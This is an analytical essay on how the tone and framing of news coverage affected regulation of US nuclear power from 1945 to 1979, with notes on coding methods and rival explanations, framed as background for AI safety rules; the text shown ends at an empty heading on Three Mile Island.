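# How the tone of news coverage shaped the regulation of nuclear power, GM food and nanotechnology, and what that suggests for AI safety rules

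## How news coverage could change regulation

Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) all provoked public arguments about risk, and each ended up with different rules in different countries. People often credit or blame the press for such rules, reasoning that alarming coverage frightens the public and governments respond with restrictions. Legislators have begun to write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and they can learn from the three older technologies how such rules arise and how well they last.

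News coverage could contribute to two kinds of backlash, either of which could upset the AI rules. A backlash against AI is public anger at the technology or its makers, which usually brings demands for more restriction. A backlash against AI regulation is an organised political effort to repeal, block or weaken the rules. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Why So Sad* (2017) that slanted coverage can drive public opinion and then policymakers towards "unnecessary, unwarranted, or unwise policy interventions". This argument depends on claims about what articles contain, what readers take from them and what officials do next, and any of these could be wrong.

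### Tone, volume, frame and salience

Tone is whether a news item presents a technology favourably, unfavourably or neutrally. Volume is the number of items on a subject in a given period, whatever their tone. A frame is the storyline that defines what an issue is about, such as progress, runaway technology or public accountability. Salience is how important an issue seems to the public or to politicians at a given time, so researchers cannot measure it by analysing news coverage.

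To measure tone, a research team draws a sample, for instance every article in two newspapers over ten years that mentions nuclear power. It then writes a codebook, the rules that human coders follow. The codebook has to settle awkward cases: whether a hostile quotation makes an article unfavourable when the reporter stays neutral, or whether a story about a cancelled plant is bad news for the technology or only for its owner. Two or more people code the same batch separately, and the team compares their answers. Coders who merely guessed would still agree some of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two coders, does this as follows:

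kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 articles, and each labels 50 unfavourable, 30 neutral and 20 favourable. By chance, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of the articles. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.68, which is usable for a judgement as subjective as tone, although the coders still disagree on 20 articles. Software that scores words needs a similar check against human readers, because "radiation" and "risk" also appear in reassuring articles.

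A simple index sums up the result:

tone index = (favourable items − unfavourable items) / all items

It runs from −1, when every item is unfavourable, to +1, when every item is favourable. The invented cases below all score −0.3.

| Invented year of coverage | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral | All items | Tone index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little coverage | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | −0.3 |
| Heavy coverage | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 | −0.3 |
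| Heavy and divided coverage | 350 | 650 | 0 | 1,000 | −0.3 |

A regular reader could easily miss a subject covered in 10 articles a year, but hardly anyone could miss one covered in 1,000, or nearly three a day. The index also doesn't distinguish a press that is mostly mild from one in which every article takes a side. A study that reports only the index therefore leaves out much of what might matter politically.

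Entman (1993), in *Framing*, also objected to this kind of counting because coders often total the positive and negative messages as if all had equal influence, when a headline or a repeated image may outweigh a dozen remarks lower down. Entman describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them prominent, which can serve to define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war often did all four, presenting a civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as wicked, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

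Frame and tone can vary independently. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet points out that any frame can carry supporting, opposing or neutral arguments. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) gives the example of economic consequences, a frame that conservatives used to oppose action on climate change and environmentalists later used to promote "green jobs". Heavy coverage also does not necessarily make an issue a public priority. In December 2008, soon after climate coverage in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* had reached a record high, a poll asked Americans what the government's top priority should be. One per cent named climate change or the environment, and more than 40 per cent named the economy.

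### Routes from coverage to rules

The most familiar way news coverage can change regulation is through public opinion. Coverage makes a risk look larger, readers come to want protection, they tell pollsters or vote accordingly, and officials respond with a rule. Ikefuji, Magnus and Wang recount that scholars nicknamed the crudest version of this idea the "hypodermic needle theory" because it supposes that the media inject their messages straight into people's opinions. ITIF gives the example of digital privacy, where policymakers justify new rules by citing surveys of consumers' attitudes. ITIF thinks press coverage has probably distorted those attitudes.

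Some survey evidence fits part of this route. *Attention to News Media, Emotional Responses, and Policy Preferences* reports that people in South Korea who followed science news about fine dust pollution felt more anxiety, and that anxious people were more likely to support preventive policies. Attention to political news was associated with anger and fear, which were in turn associated with support for punitive policies. This was one survey on one issue, and people who already worry about dust may seek out news about it. Evidence on tone itself is mixed. *News Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Social Media* cites one team that found positive or negative articles had only limited effects on the emotion in readers' comments, and other work that found stronger reactions to negative news.

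News coverage may change regulation without changing public opinion first. Politicians seldom have a good poll on a technical subject, so they may take a run of hostile articles as a sign that voters are worried and introduce a bill. Dunwoody, in *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, suggests that politicians may be the most important audience for media stories. The politicians' response can then make voters worry. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes leaders who sense public concern and talk about an issue, which raises the concern and gives the leaders reason to talk about it more. It calls such self-reinforcing change positive feedback.

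News coverage can also change regulation more slowly, by helping to move an issue to a new venue, meaning an institution with power to decide it, such as a committee, agency, court, state legislature or ballot. Baumgartner and Jones based their theory of venues partly on the history of American nuclear power, and *Understanding Public Policy* (Cairney, 2011) sets out its steps. At first, a small circle of officials, companies and experts makes policy in one venue. The circle depends on a favourable policy image, the public's shared understanding of a policy, which mixes facts with feelings about them. Its members discourage outsiders by presenting the subject as technical or dull. Critics who lose in that venue try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. Newcomers in the second venue have different concerns and arguments, the policy image changes, and a third venue then has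 reason to step in. Journalists help by looking for new angles, which gives an audience to people the original circle had ignored, and by reporting one venue's decisions to the others.

After the Second World War, the Department of Agriculture, the chemical industry and the agriculture committees in Congress ran American pesticide policy, supported by public enthusiasm for "progress through chemistry". In 1957 two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly, and in 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop that carried pesticide residue. Attention in the press and Congress moved from the economic benefits of pesticides to their effects on health and the environment. By the late 1960s environmental groups had allies in Congress, the courts, and federal and state agencies, and enforced regulation then rose steeply. In Cairney's account, the failures and the ban were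 trigger events, which are accidents, scandals or discoveries that suddenly raise attention to a risk. The change in coverage came after them, so it cannot have started the process, though it may well have spread it.

Local governments can serve as the new venue. *No Fracking Way* finds that *Gasland*, a documentary about hydraulic fracturing for gas, increased online searches, social media discussion and newspaper coverage. Local screenings contributed to protests, which affected the passage of local moratoria in the states above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in the eastern United States. A national opinion poll might have missed the people who mattered here, who attended a screening and then a town meeting.

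A brief burst of news coverage can lead to a lasting rule, even though press attention usually fades quickly. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers what a solution would cost and loses interest. But Cairney, drawing on Baumgartner and Jones, points out that organisations governments create at the peak of attention go on working after the attention has gone.

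Companies and retailers can also act before the law does. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe a sequence in which a heightened sense of risk changes behaviour, which in turn has secondary impacts. Pidgeon, Kasperson and Slovic, in a later book on the same framework, also called *The Social Amplification of Risk*, include the stigmatisation of technologies, economic losses and regulation among those impacts. For example, a supermarket chain that fears a boycott can drop an ingredient within weeks. Suppliers then lose their market, and when a legislature debates a ban, the firms that would have fought it have less to defend. For this to happen, coverage has to persuade a few purchasing managers that customers might object, though the customers may never have held a firm view.

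### Rival accounts

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the quantity of coverage, because "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias", where "conservative" means cautious. On this view, the 1,000 articles in the invented example would produce far more opposition than the 10, even though both sets have the same index, and a large amount of balanced reporting could hurt a technology more than a small amount of hostile reporting.

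There is reason to think the volume of news coverage matters. Andrews and Caren (2010) cite the argument that a message can spread further when editors make it more visible. *Medicine in the Popular Press* describes an investigation by Combs and Slovic in which people's estimates of how common each cause of death was followed how often newspapers reported it and bore no relation to actual death rates. But people can misjudge a risk without opposing a technology. Mazur, who hypothesized that more coverage increases opposition, had measured opposition only indirectly, through signs such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. When Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, studied media content and public reactions to biotechnology in a single research design, the data did not support the hypothesis. One negative result on one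 technology does not refute it, but the claim that volume alone is enough looks doubtful.

Kasperson and colleagues asked why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern and large economic effects. They proposed that psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the response to a hazard, and called this the social amplification of risk. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* describes two stages. In the first, information about the risk passes through "stations", which include scientists, opinion leaders and the news media. In the second, audiences and institutions respond. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) applies the idea to small radiation exposures, which can have ripple effects far beyond the people they reach. Experimental work lends the first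 stage some support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a study in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk in it grew. Because the framework allows for both amplification and attenuation, it can describe almost any outcome afterwards, but it predicts little until someone specifies which processes should dominate in a given case.

Political scientists who study "indexing" argue that influence runs from politics to the news, because journalists adjust the range of views they report to the range of disagreement among officials and party leaders. Before the Gulf War of 1991, as Entman describes it, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or impose sanctions first and probably go to war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly part of their debate, and journalists barely considered it. If that pattern holds for technology,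 a split among politicians and experts explains both the hostile coverage and the regulation. Oliver and Maney's study of one city is compatible with this, since protests about matters before the legislature received the most coverage there. Indexing has limits, however. According to *Theory of Media Politics*, journalists value a voice of their own at least as much as a big audience, and they have no interest in helping politicians get their story out.

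Others think institutions and economic interests matter more than the press. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, which Baumgartner and Jones describe, an official divides benefits between business and consumers. If the official favours one side too heavily, the other mobilises and backs a challenger, so policy stays within a limited range. Jonathan Bendor and Terry Moe's 1985 model adds agency heads who want larger budgets and legislators who want re-election, and it also settles into a balance of power. On this view, organised interests soon counteract a wave of bad press, and the lasting differences between countries come from who has power and who bears the cost. Baumgartner and Jones accept that most policy works like this most of the time, but they object that such models treat institutions as fixed, when political conflict sometimes reshapes them.

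### Elite cues and partisan sorting

All these accounts become harder to test when political parties disagree. Few people study technical issues closely, so many rely on elite cues, which are public signals from politicians, parties or other trusted leaders about which side to take. These cues do not divide voters while leaders of rival parties hold similar positions. As those positions move further apart, a process called elite polarization, Republican and Democratic voters hear different views from people they trust. Over time, voters' opinions come to line up with their party's, which is called partisan sorting.

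Nisbet's account of the US climate debate shows the sequence. In the 1990s the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised members of Congress to present the science as uncertain and to stress the economic cost of action, and conservative think tanks and politicians used both arguments. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, was the most prominent voice on the other side, and opponents could dismiss his warnings as liberal alarmism. Over the decade to 2009, a growing majority of Republicans questioned climate science, while a growing majority of Democrats accepted it. The divide remained after researchers controlled for education and knowledge, so a lack of information does not explain it. The old cues were also hard to undo. Senator John McCain and California governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, both Republicans, called for action, but this did not close the gap.

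Sorting by party can leave average opinion unchanged. If half of each party supports a rule, and support then rises to 70 per cent in one party and falls to 30 per cent in the other, a national poll of two equal parties still shows 50 per cent. But the rule now has majority support in only one party, so a change of government puts it at risk. The tone of coverage also loses some of its influence. Nisbet reports that Republicans who discounted climate change also tended to think the mainstream press exaggerated it, so a more alarming article might only confirm their distrust.

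### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

The easiest way to test these explanations is to compare dates. If the press changes rules through public opinion, coverage should turn first, opinion next and policy last. If indexing is right, leaders should split before coverage turns hostile. A rule that arrives while polls are flat suggests that politicians were responding to their own reading of the news, a friendly venue or pressure from business. Order alone doesn't prove cause, because an accident can move the press, the public and the regulator one after another without any of them influencing the others. It also helps to know when a relationship appears and disappears. *Relationship Between Media Coverage and Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccination Uptake in Denmark* found a significant correlation between coverage and vaccination in 1998–2004, when fears about the vaccine's safety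 dominated the discussion. That suggests the content of the news mattered as well as its quantity, although the study measured parents' behaviour, not changes in the law.

Comparing countries holds some of these influences steady. If two countries had similar coverage but different rules, that would count against any explanation based on the press alone and would direct attention to courts, federal structures, farm lobbies or parties. But countries are not independent of one another. Mazur (2009), in *American Generation of Environmental Warnings*, found that reporting on global warming and on avian influenza rose and fell almost together in newspapers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland and Australia. The surge of concern about avian flu that began in October 2005 came from a burst of preparation by the US federal government. The peaks in coverage in all five countries may therefore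 have had a single political cause, which was action that a government was already taking.

Experiments are best at testing how wording affects opinion, because the researcher decides who reads what. In a well-known example that Entman describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the question said that the first would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When it said that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. Outside experiments, people also encounter competing stories, repeated coverage and party labels, and the effects of news may be weaker or shorter. Field research comes closer to these conditions. The Harvard Gazette reported a study by the political scientist Gary King showing that even small and medium-sized outlets can have a marked effect on the national conversation.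 But changing that conversation is still several steps from changing the law. Nobody can assign ten years of hostile coverage to one parliament and withhold it from another, so the argument that coverage changes regulation has to rest on dates and comparisons.

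## Nuclear power in the United States, 1945 to 1979

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control of American nuclear policy to two bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians appointed by the president, took over the wartime bomb programme at the start of 1947. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, supervised the AEC. By the end of 1977 neither body existed, opponents of nuclear power had won court cases and restrictions in state legislatures, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. Magazine coverage had turned hostile before most of this happened, so the press is an obvious possible cause.

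### A regulator that promoted the industry

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could own and run reactors under an AEC licence. The commission now had to develop nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build reactors and protect the public from those reactors. The last two duties could conflict, because an AEC official who held up a licence slowed the spread of a technology that other AEC officials were promoting. The AEC remained the main federal safety regulator until 1975 (Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). But weapons and promotion took most of its attention and resources, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work.

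The Joint Committee protected the industry in Congress. Most bills go through separate committees in the House and the Senate, so an opponent who fails in one can try the other. The Joint Committee's leading members wanted more reactors, and because it handled nuclear bills for both houses, a senator with doubts had no other committee to turn to.

Taxpayers and electricity customers carried much of the financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, most of which the government would pay. Utilities were mostly regulated monopolies that could charge customers for the cost of a new plant plus a return on the investment, so shareholders could still profit from an expensive plant. The first large American nuclear plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a free-market history of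 the industry, dates the construction boom to 1963–1972. In 1971, near the end of that boom, the country had only 22 commercial reactors, which supplied 2.4 per cent of its electricity, according to a Manhattan Institute timeline. Most Americans therefore had no direct experience of a nuclear plant and depended on other people's descriptions.

### How the arrangement came apart

The AEC's first major defeat came from a court ruling. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that kept this duty as light as possible. For instance, its licensing boards had to weigh environmental effects only if someone in the case raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. On 23 July 1971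 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them, and Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC did not appeal. Licensing slowed sharply while it carried out the full reviews now required, which covered effects such as the warm water that plants released into rivers and bays.

Press coverage probably had little influence on this ruling. The Act applied to dams and highways as much as to reactors, and Congress passed it out of a general concern for the environment. Hostile articles about nuclear power may have encouraged people to join or fund the lawsuit, but the judges could decide the case from the statute and the commission's own rules alone.

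The AEC's safety work came under attack next. From January 1972 into 1973, the commission held public hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which are supposed to flood an overheating reactor with water. Scientists and lawyers working with critics, notably the Union of Concerned Scientists, could question the commission's experts, and it emerged that some of those experts doubted the systems would work as the AEC had claimed. Reporters could now find doubts about reactor safety among officials as well as protesters. The theory of indexing, described earlier, predicts more critical news when officials disagree among themselves.

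Congress then split the Atomic Energy Commission. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and in January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. Critics had long objected to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. But the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had also persuaded the White House that it needed a single agency for energy research, so the split suited both supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

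The Joint Committee lasted two more years. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, the Senate reassigned its work in February, and Congress formally abolished it later that year. Several committees then shared responsibility for nuclear power, and some of their members had no attachment to the industry.

California restricted new nuclear plants in 1976, even though its voters rejected a stricter ballot measure. Activists had collected enough signatures to put Proposition 15, which could have forced existing reactors to cut their output or close, on the 8 June ballot. Days before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder laws, which the legislature had passed partly because the ballot measure made a compromise attractive. The most important one barred the state from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose permanently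 of their most radioactive waste. Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures in November, but California's new laws stayed in force.

None of the federal changes split neatly along party lines. Democrats controlled Congress throughout, and Republican presidents signed both the environmental law and the law that broke up the AEC. *Can Nuclear Go Local* (Lovering and Hobbs Baker, 2021) describes a long-standing gap among voters, with support for nuclear power 15 to 20 percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. That gap still leaves many supporters in both parties, and in the 1970s politicians in either party could call for stricter oversight without opposing their colleagues.

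### When the magazines turned

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced this history in their 1991 article *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*. They tracked the tone of coverage over decades using the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of articles in American general magazines. They judged each article by its title, asking in effect whether an industry leader would have been pleased or unhappy to see it. They then counted the articles published each year and calculated the shares that looked favourable and unfavourable. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book that followed, lists the other records they coded, including the *New York Times*, congressional documents, stock indices and data on regulation.

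Coding titles takes little work, even for half a century of articles, but it is a crude measure of tone. A reassuring article might have a title such as "Nuclear power: how safe?" Magazines also reached a different audience from television, where many Americans got their news by the 1970s. If editors' taste in headlines changed over the period, some of the apparent change in tone would be a change in style. A large and lasting shift is still informative, because a few misjudged titles could not produce it.

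Article titles were largely favourable through the 1950s and early 1960s. The balance shifted in the late 1960s, and from the early 1970s coverage was much more extensive and hostile titles regularly outnumbered favourable ones. Congressional hearings then multiplied, and committees that had not traditionally overseen the industry held more of them. Regulators issued more rules, and courts and states became more active. Investors lost enthusiasm for the industry later. Baumgartner and Jones call the result "subsystem collapse". Their definition, which Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, covers changes that let interests unsympathetic to an industry intrude on policy "in critical ways".

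The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 came about a decade after magazine coverage turned hostile, so it cannot have caused the change. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the break-up of the AEC also came too late to have caused it. This order would be expected if the press led Congress and the regulators.

But something else may have influenced both the magazines and the politicians. In the late 1960s the environmental movement was growing quickly, scientists inside and outside the AEC were arguing about radiation limits, and companies were applying to build much larger reactors in many more places. Each of these gave editors something new to print and gave officials a reason to hold a hearing, even if no official read the magazines. Baumgartner and Jones did not use a statistical method that could separate these influences. Their proposal describes the analysis as a simple, non-technical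 presentation of trends over time. In their theory, image and venue also reinforce each other, so after the first year or two there is no clear way to say which came first.

Public opinion fits the press-led account less well. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* describes Americans as convinced in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter" and just as firmly convinced two decades later that it was dangerous, but polls and votes suggest a slower and less complete change. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 58 per cent of Americans in 1971 would have accepted a nuclear plant in their own community, although the magazines had already turned against nuclear power. Lovering and Hobbs Baker note that support was generally high during the oil crisis of the 1970s, and voters rejected anti-nuclear ballot measures in 1976. Support did slip before 1979, but Congress, the courts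 and California acted while most Americans still accepted the technology. If hostile coverage influenced them, it did so more by reaching officials and activists and helping a minority to organise than by converting the public.

### From progress to runaway technology

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied what people thought was wrong with nuclear power, a question that favourable and unfavourable titles do little to answer. They examined television network news, the newsmagazines *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report*, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on the periods around major events between the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986. They identified seven "packages", each consisting of a frame and the images, slogans and examples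 that usually go with it.

| Package | Storyline | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is the next step in economic and technical development, and its opponents fear change | For |
| Energy independence | The country needs its own reactors so that foreign oil producers cannot hold it to ransom | For |
| Soft paths | Reactors belong to a wasteful, centralised way of life, and society should choose conservation and small-scale energy | Against |
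| Public accountability | Companies and captured officials hide the dangers and answer to nobody | Against |
| Not cost effective | Reactors are a bad investment compared with the alternatives | Against |
| Runaway | People have released a force they cannot control and must live with the consequences | Mostly against, but resigned |
| Devil's bargain | Society gets cheap power now and will pay a terrible price later | Torn |

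From 1945 until well into the 1960s, the progress package had almost no competition in news coverage of nuclear power. Journalists wrote about the terror of the bomb, but they usually treated peaceful reactors as the happy alternative to it. In October 1966 part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The accident received very little attention at the time, though it would be a major news story today. Gamson and Modigliani argue that journalists using the progress package had no ready way to see such an event as a sign of something wrong. Three Mile Island is an imperfect comparison, because that accident lasted for days in public view and led families to leave their homes. Still, the Fermi episode suggests that an accident does not automatically become a political event.

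In the 1970s, the view of nuclear power as progress survived but had to compete with several others. After the oil embargo, supporters argued for nuclear power as a route to energy independence. Environmental groups promoted "soft paths" such as conservation and renewable energy, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his allies called for public accountability, and critics of the economics described reactors as a poor bargain. This competition began before the Three Mile Island accident. By the time of the accident, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, public accountability and runaway technology had become the main ways to interpret the news. *Time* put a dark picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and poor management at other plants, since the public accountability view focuses attention on such failures.

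The change in packages matters for regulation because each package implies different remedies. Someone who accepts the public accountability package has a reason to demand an independent regulator, open hearings and tougher enforcement. The AEC's critics asked for all of these and partly got them. The runaway package suggests few remedies and mostly expresses fear or, in cartoons, resigned humor. A simple tone index would count both packages as negative.

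Gamson and Modigliani also treat media discourse and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side, without claiming that news coverage caused public opinion. They use the packages to help interpret poll results, such as the fall in support before Three Mile Island. Activists and dissenting scientists had usually made the arguments in the hostile packages before journalists reported them, though editors could decide which ones reached a large audience. Olds, in *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, applied a related method to opponents' own rhetoric from 1945 to 1979 and found four successive packages: Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. Olds concludes that antinuclear rhetoric existed beyond what the media reported.

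### Scientists, journalists and the question of bias

Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, propose that certain elite groups' worry about new technology partly stands in for a deeper ideological criticism of American society. They conclude from surveys of scientists, journalists and other leaders, and from a study of news content, that journalists' ideologies influenced their coverage. They also argue that this coverage helped give the public a false idea of what scientists believed.

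*Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* (1986), published in The Christian Science Monitor just after Chernobyl, gave some of the figures on expert opinion and news coverage. In a poll of 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, respondents endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one, and two in three said they would live near a reactor. But in major coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983, antinuclear stories outnumbered pronuclear ones by two to one, both on network television and in the leading newsmagazines. About 60 per cent of the judgements on particular safety issues were negative. Among the experts whom reporters cited, critics outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in the newsmagazines and by five to one on television. The negative coverage began before Three Mile Island and increased after it.

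Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, describe a companion survey that compared the answers of 279 energy scientists with those of the people who made nuclear policy. For the policy group, they sent a questionnaire in October 1980 to 472 leading figures in industry, finance, Congress, the regulatory agencies, research and activist groups, and 274 replied.

| Group | What the survey found |
|---|---|
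| Energy scientists | 95% supported nuclear power and 70% wanted to develop it rapidly |
| Outside experts | 95% supported it and 69% wanted rapid development |
| Nuclear industry leaders | 93% wanted rapid development |
| Congress, and regulators outside the NRC | About four in five favoured development |
| Activist leaders | All wanted to halt development, and 67% also wanted to dismantle existing plants |

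The gap between the views of experts overall and those of the experts in the news is large, and it is the most persuasive part of the case. A viewer who heard five critics for every supporter could easily conclude that most scientists were worried. But Rothman and Lichter's article in the *Monitor* offers a reason for the gap besides bias. Antinuclear scientists were much more willing to speak in public and to write popular articles, so reporters on deadline were more likely to quote them.

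Other parts of the argument are weaker. A count of negative stories cannot show bias without an estimate of what an unbiased count would be. The years from 1970 to 1983 included a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island, and reporters covering "nuclear safety" will write about things that go wrong. Reporters also don't have to cover each view in proportion to the number of scientists who hold it. If one in five energy scientists finds the risks unacceptable, as Cohen and Lichter's figures show, a journalist has good reason to ask why.

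The surveys also have weaknesses. Of the 274 policy figures, 127 were industry leaders and only 12 were activists, and just 27 per cent of those surveyed in Congress replied. The questionnaire went out in 1980, after the magazines, the courts and the states had all changed their approach to nuclear power, so the answers cannot show what editors or regulators thought in the late 1960s. Support for the industry among people who work in or near it may also reflect self-interest as well as knowledge. Cohen and Lichter themselves raise the possibility that the NRC's strong support for nuclear power might reflect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, though they add that outside experts held similar views.

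Plutzer (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, notes that several lines of research trace elites' views on the safety of nuclear energy and genetic engineering mainly to political ideology, and treats Rothman and Lichter's "liberal bias theory" as a hypothesis to test on three elite groups. If ideology shapes judgements about risk, it should shape those of supporters as well as critics, so it would be unfair to attribute only the critics' views to politics.

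Cohen and Lichter were surprised to find that rules had grown stricter although most regulators, and most of the members of Congress who replied, still favoured nuclear power. Hostile coverage had therefore not turned most of these officials against it. Cohen and Lichter conclude that activists had acquired "a kind of veto power", which they attribute to outspoken antinuclear scientists and a sympathetic national press. The courts, licensing hearings and state laws of the 1970s are a more direct explanation, because they let a determined minority delay a plant without persuading most officials.

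### Demand, costs and cancelled orders

The history of reactor orders is the biggest problem for the press account. *Nuclear curse* (1969), a trade notice, reported that utilities placed record orders in 1966 and 1967 and that sales fell well below that level in 1968. The drop came at about the time magazines turned against nuclear power, but orders recovered strongly in the early 1970s even as coverage grew more hostile. In 1973 utilities ordered about forty reactors, more than in any earlier year, and by 1975 they were ordering only a handful. Several years of hostile coverage cannot easily explain a boom followed by a collapse within two years.

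The economy can. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, an analysis with Nathan Hultman, points first to electricity demand. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, demand grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth dropped to around 3 per cent. Because a nuclear plant takes so long to plan and build, the difference is enormous. Suppose that a utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts is planning for ten years ahead:

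at 7 per cent growth: 10,000 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 19,700 megawatts

at 3 per cent growth: 10,000 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 13,400 megawatts

If the utility has planned for the first figure and gets the second, it has on order more than 6,000 megawatts that nobody needs, roughly the output of six large reactors. American utilities did something like this on a national scale. Their spare capacity appears in the reserve margin:

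reserve margin = (installed capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

Utilities usually aim for a reserve margin of 15 to 20 per cent, and Koomey finds that they achieved this from 1966 to 1973. The margin rose to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order more plants, even if news coverage of nuclear power is favourable.

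Costs were rising as well. The industry had rushed from small reactors to large ones before it had much experience of running either, and many projects began construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete. Engineers then had to change plants already under construction. Interest rates, which matter a great deal to a project that earns nothing for years, climbed to around 20 per cent at the end of the decade. According to Koomey, utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* counts more than 120 cancelled orders in total. About 40 per cent of the cancellations came before the accident, according to Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013). That would be around fifty reactors. In *Nuclear Power in the USA*, even the World Nuclear Association,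 the industry's trade body, attributes the lack of new construction starts from 1977 until 2013 largely to cheaper gas generation and to the delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

Some defenders of nuclear power reply that opponents caused the delays and much of the expense. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* accepts that interest rates and recession contributed, but calls the growing regulatory burden "paramount" and says that activists set out to turn the public, and through it the government, against the industry. Activists legally challenged 73 per cent of licence applications in the early 1970s. On this view, hostile coverage helped to produce the regulations that made reactors expensive, so the press and the economy are not rival explanations.

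This could be true of many individual plants, because lawsuits and design changes cost money and delays are very expensive when interest rates are high. But it does not explain the surplus of generating capacity, which would have made new reactors unattractive even at a stable price. Construction times are ambiguous evidence too. Koomey finds that the shortest construction time was about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, and rose steeply for plants begun in 1973 and 1974. Those later plants were still under construction when demand weakened and when the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Koomey calls the pattern suggestive, not conclusive. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs without a comparable accident, so American regulators cannot be the whole explanation.

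The structure of American government may have affected how much opponents could add to the cost of nuclear power. Wikisum's *The political economy or nuclear power*, a set of anonymous notes on a 1995 chapter by Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth, describes a comparison with Japan, where nuclear construction grew rapidly as American construction declined. Economists had attributed the difference to higher building costs in the United States. Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth attributed those higher costs to the number of "veto players", the people or institutions that can each block a decision. After 1971 an American utility had to satisfy a court enforcing environmental law, an independent safety regulator, several congressional committees and, in places like California, a state legislature. Critics who lost in one of these could try the next, while the utility kept paying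 interest on a half-built plant.

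## Nuclear power after the accidents, 1979 to 2026

The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 all came after American news coverage had turned hostile and reactor orders had almost stopped. They can still help explain what a trigger event adds to a dispute already under way, and why the same accident led one country to close its reactors but barely affected policy in a neighbouring country.

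### Three Mile Island

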